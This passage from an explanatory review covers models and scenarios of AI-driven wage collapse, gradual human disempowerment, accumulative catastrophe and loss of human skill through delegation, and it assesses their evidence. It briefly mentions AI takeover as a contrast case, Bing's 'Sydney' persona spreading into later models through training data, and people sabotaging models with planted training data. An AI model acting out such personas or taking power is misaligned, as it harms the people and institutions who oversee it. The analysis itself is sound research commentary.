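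Whether wages fall therefore depends on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast AI automates tasks. With 19 machines instead of nine, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%, and the wage at 90% automation is 3.6 instead of 1.0. But if AI eventually automates every task, wages collapse however many machines there are. Wages can keep rising for ever only if enough tasks always remain too complex for AI, and investment keeps up as AI automates the others.

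In the example, the wage falls from its peak to its floor while automation rises by 22 percentage points. That would take eleven years at two points a year, and just over two years at ten. We can't predict the speed from the model or from current data. The model assumes that workers move between tasks instantly and that everyone finds work, so it leaves out unemployment, which could make the transition worse. Its most useful lesson is that rising wages are not good evidence against a later collapse.

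### Saved up for a recession

Firms do not always replace workers as soon as they can. When business is good, reorganising a department costs sales, and managers have little reason to upset their staff. In a recession there are fewer sales to lose, and firms are cutting jobs anyway. If AI makes 2% of the remaining jobs in an occupation unnecessary each year, and employers keep everyone until a downturn eight years later, about 15% of the jobs could disappear in that downturn.

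There is some evidence that American firms have behaved this way. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly-line work, which computers and other machines have gradually taken over since the 1980s. They found that essentially all the job losses in these occupations happened during downturns. Many of the jobs lost in earlier recessions came back when the economy recovered, but those lost in the recessions since 1990 did not.

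Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found a possible explanation in online job advertisements. After the recession of 2007 to 2009, employers raised their skill requirements more in the American cities it hit hardest. The higher requirements were still there in 2015, long after the labour market had begun to recover, and came with more investment in equipment. This suggests that firms had made lasting changes to how they worked and weren't just being choosier while many people were looking for jobs.

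The pattern may not hold everywhere. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found that industries with more routine work had not recovered jobs more slowly in recent decades. They concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. AI may also give firms less reason to wait for a recession, because a subscription costs less than new machinery. American firms already cut hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI while total employment was growing. But most have kept their experienced staff, and a recession would make that more expensive.

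## Scenarios and models in which a whole society tips

A recession in which employers made years of postponed job cuts at once would be a shock, but courts, banks and governments could keep working through it. Some writers think AI could do more damage and end people's control over society as a whole. Nobody has observed such a change, so the evidence consists of written scenarios and mathematical models, which are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to a sudden break.

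### Influence that drains away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. This is partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more importantly because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people, which AI could change.

Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, companies have less reason to care what people want. Competition also pushes companies to hand decisions, not just work, to AI. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

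Ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so those that ruin their followers have tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on stories would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody persona called Sydney and users posted their conversations with it online. The posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

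States depend on people for taxes, and on officials, soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. Governments funded mainly by oil already have less need to please their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing could depend on its citizens even less.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the government for money even though it no longer depended on them.

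Each step can make sense to the firm or government that takes it, so none of this requires an AI to seize power. People might get richer for a long time while they lose influence, a stage that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the later stage, absolute disempowerment, people could struggle to afford land, energy and food. Institutions would therefore get worse at serving people long before they broke down, and the national accounts might show growth throughout.

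Parts of the process could still be abrupt. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a wage collapse like the one in Korinek and Suh's model, and they list possible tipping points as a question for research. They claim that people could lose control without a sudden break, which leaves open whether one will happen.

### Small harms and a large trigger

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, does expect gradual harm to end in an abrupt collapse. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. Similarly, a small storm can turn a lake turbid if the lake is already near its threshold.

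Her scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes its name from the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices give attackers millions of ways into networks.

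Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official instructions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in this scenario, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the earlier erosion. A smaller trigger, such as a regional blackout that a society in 2025 would have survived, would test the idea better.

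Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, partly because those same connections let countries share vaccines and supplies. Like links between banks, connections can absorb small shocks and spread large ones. Her account has no equations yet, so we can't use it to calculate how large a shock must be before connections spread it rather than absorb it. She recommends simulations and monitoring to find out.

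### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. The accounts contain many feedbacks that make the harm worse and hardly any that limit it. Jedlička expects people to form opinions about what is happening to them, organise and fight, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. People who depend on AI for income or companionship might form a bloc to defend it against those who have lost jobs or freedom because of it. The same loss of influence is also unlikely to happen everywhere at once, because the European Union has stronger protection for workers and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies use AI.

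This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, but the historical evidence that resistance changes the outcome is weaker than it looks. The machine-breakers did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. Union activity also explained little about which American cities switched to dial telephones.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect resistance to become less effective. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a government has to listen to protesters partly because its police might refuse to act against them. AI could weaken both kinds of pressure. When Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the studios could not yet replace them. The two views are compatible if resistance works early on and becomes less effective later. In that case, much depends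 on whether people object before they become replaceable.

Institutions may also be too busy to respond. Lahlou (2025) argues in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* that AI floods officials with information and complicated decisions, which leaves them less able to govern AI. The paper presents no new data, and the cases so far are mixed. The curl project adapted quickly when it was overloaded, while American federal courts have changed much less.

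### A break caused by expectations

A bank can fail because enough customers believe that it will. Jedlička applies the same reasoning to the *technological singularity*, the idea that AI will reach a point after which progress becomes explosive. If enough people believe this point is near, they may act as if it had already begun. Jedlička calls the result a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. It could come years before the technology, or even prevent it from being developed.

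For Jedlička, a society tips only if its response to AI becomes powerful enough to redirect how companies develop or use AI, or how governments control it. Protests, a backlash or slow regulation are not enough.

People are already responding in many ways to the AI they anticipate. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading developer did. More recent opposition has included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by planting bad training data, and union campaigns. Jedlička wrote in August 2026 that the protests were not yet large enough to stop AI from spreading. A proposed law does not count as slowing AI until it passes and changes what companies build or release. So far, opposition has not visibly slowed the growth of METR's time horizons.

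Governments could still change how they supervise AI, well before any effect on capability. Jedlička's definition sets no minimum size for such a change, so supporters could count a minor rule as a social singularity and critics could dismiss a major one. A stricter test would require that a government or company abandoned a major AI project within months because of what it expected future systems to do. The fall in software shares in February 2026 was an abrupt response to expectations, but it would not meet this test because it moved investors' money without redirecting AI.

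The lack of a large movement today is also weak evidence that none is coming. In Granovetter's model of a riot, two almost identical crowds can behave very differently, and revolutions have often surprised even their participants.

### When less skill leads to more delegation

Two models from 2026 replace these broad stories with equations about one mechanism, the loss of human skill. The first comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They follow people's skill, *H*, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1, as does the AI's capability, *K*. Skill changes according to

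dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning. It needs practice, so it shrinks as people delegate more, and it needs existing skill to build on. The small number *ε*, set to 0.01, lets people start again from nothing. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Delegation itself changes according to

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (the *γ* term) and when other people delegate (the *δ* term).

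The sudden collapse comes from the second equation. As people lose skill, the AI's advantage over them grows, so they delegate more and lose skill faster. If they delegated a fixed share of their work, there would be no sudden collapse. With equal rates of learning and forgetting, skill would settle at about 0.89 if they delegated 10% of tasks, 0.67 at 25% and nearly zero at 50%.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation in skill and delegation. When AI capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90 and less than 0.05 when it was 0.95. Skill fell most steeply near a capability of 0.85, which they call the critical threshold.

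Without the random variation, full skill with no delegation remains a stable state for any AI capability below 1. Complete dependence is also stable. The table gives the balance point between these two states when the rates of learning and forgetting are equal and *γ* equals *δ*.

| AI capability | Skill at the balance point | Delegation at the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 22% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 14% |
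| 0.85 | 0.92 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5% |

As AI improves, the balance point moves closer to full skill, so a smaller disturbance can tip people into dependence. Park and colleagues attribute the threshold at 0.85 to random disturbances of this kind.

The simulated people become completely dependent at an AI capability of 0.85 partly because of where Park and colleagues chose to start them. They begin with a skill of about 0.80 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. With the rates used in the table, people who start there reach full skill if AI capability is 0.50 and become completely dependent if it is 0.85, even without randomness. When Park and colleagues instead started people at a skill of 0.95 and 2% delegation, again without randomness, skill stayed near 1 until AI capability reached 1.

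### What the studies of lost skill measured

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from four studies of people who used AI or other automation. They chose most of the other values themselves, including the strength of social pressure, the amount of random variation and the share of professional tasks that AI can do (70%).

The best of the four studies is a trial Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with high-school students learning mathematics. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who practised without AI. Students whose version gave hints but not answers did about as well as those without AI. This is strong evidence that the wrong kind of help can harm learning. But the students were learning new material, so the result shows that they learned less, though Park and colleagues treat it as forgetting.

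Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before they started using it and 22% afterwards. These doctors already had the skill, so the study is closer to what the model describes. But it compared different patients at different times, so something other than AI may have caused part of the fall.

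The other two estimates need stronger assumptions. One study found a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of satellite navigation and their spatial memory. Park and colleagues convert this into a 30% loss of skill, but a correlation measures how closely two things go together, not how much memory people lost. In the second study, 38% of airline pilots failed a basic test of awareness. Park and colleagues count this as a 38% fall in the average pilot's skill, even though a pilot who narrowly fails a test has not lost the whole skill.

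Each of these studies supplies only one number, and some forgetting rate will always fit a single number, so they can't show whether skill falls smoothly or suddenly. The colonoscopy result implies that people forget 2% of a skill per week, while the pilots' result implies 0.2% per month, which is more than 40 times slower. Because the rates use different units of time, a simulation of 200 steps could represent a few years or much longer.

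Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It explained about 95% of the variation with three parameters, while a separate straight line for each country fitted slightly better but needed 30. The fit is good for such a simple equation, but the test used internet access as a substitute for delegation, and all the scores predate ChatGPT. The test also left out the second equation, which produces the threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not yet the threshold.

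Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs correcting. They write that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to regain half of it. Their own equation gives about 92, because people learn faster as their skill returns. If a unit is a week, that is less than two years. There is still hysteresis, because switching to a weaker AI would not be enough to restore skill when fully dependent people would still perform worse than that AI and keep delegating to it.

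One plausible remedy in the model is to make people do some of their tasks without AI. At an AI capability of 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, though they still lost most of the skill they began with. Making AI unavailable a quarter of the time had a similar effect.

To test the threshold, researchers would need to measure people's unaided skill repeatedly as they used better and better AI. A steady decline would count against the model, and so would a quick recovery by people whose skill had almost disappeared. Waiting for society to collapse is not a useful test. On Park and colleagues' measure, which compares AI with human experts on four professional benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later, but the length of the model's time step is unknown, so its defenders can always say that the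 collapse has not had time to happen.

### One exponent that makes the difference

The second model concerns the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that people maintain this ability by exploring, which includes diagnosing a problem, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes. An AI that immediately gives the answer leaves them less to explore. If *a* is the intensity of AI assistance, from 0 to 1, the amount of exploration is

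s = 0.85 − 0.6a.

People's adaptive capacity, *z*, then changes according to

dz/dt = 4sz^γ (1 − z) − (1 − s)z.

The first term is the capacity that exploration builds, and the second is the capacity that people lose when their work becomes routine. Battu chose all the numbers for illustration and did not estimate any of them from data.

The threshold depends on the exponent *γ*, which is unrelated to the *γ* in the previous model. Battu sets it to 2, so if capacity is already low and then halves, an hour of exploration rebuilds only about a quarter as much as before. The last column below shows what happens if *γ* is 1 and everything else stays the same.

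| AI assistance | Long-run capacity, *γ* = 2 | Capacity needed to avoid collapse, *γ* = 2 | Long-run capacity, *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0 | Collapse is certain | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0 | Collapse is certain | 0.25 |

When *γ* is 2, capacity declines gradually until assistance reaches about 0.583 and then collapses to zero, whereas it declines all the way without a jump when *γ* is 1. Battu justifies the higher value by pointing out that people need mentors, routines and institutional memory to rebuild a skill. That is plausible for a hospital department that has lost all its experienced surgeons, but less convincing for one person who can still take a course or learn from an AI that explains its answers.

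The table also shows how far capacity has to fall before the damage becomes permanent. If people stop using AI completely, they recover unless they have lost about 95% of their capacity. If they only cut their use to 0.50, they need a remaining capacity of at least 0.29 to recover. In this example, a short period of heavy use would therefore do little lasting harm, but a long period followed by only a partial cut in use could do permanent damage.

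Battu describes a second way in which the loss could appear suddenly. An organisation with little adaptive capacity can still do familiar work well, and has trouble only when it must switch to a very different way of working. In the model, the chance of making that switch is roughly proportional to e^(−B/z), where *B* is the difficulty of the switch and *z* is adaptive capacity. If *B* is 4 and capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a switch becomes about 150 times less likely. Managers who looked only at everyday output would not notice the loss until a new competitor, disease or technology made the old methods useless.

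AI could instead increase exploration, and therefore capacity, by asking for the user's own diagnosis first or suggesting several explanations to compare. The trial with students gives this some support, since hints did not cause the harm that ready-made answers did.

Battu proposes experiments that could prove the model wrong. Researchers could give several groups the same AI assistance at the end of a study but different amounts beforehand, then set them all an unfamiliar problem. If the groups did equally well, past use would not matter and the model would be unnecessary. Researchers could also take the AI away after different lengths of time and retrain some randomly chosen groups. The model would gain support if groups with short exposure recovered on their own but groups with slightly longer exposure recovered only after retraining. If every group recovered without help, there would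 be no reason to set *γ* above 1, and the model would no longer have a threshold.
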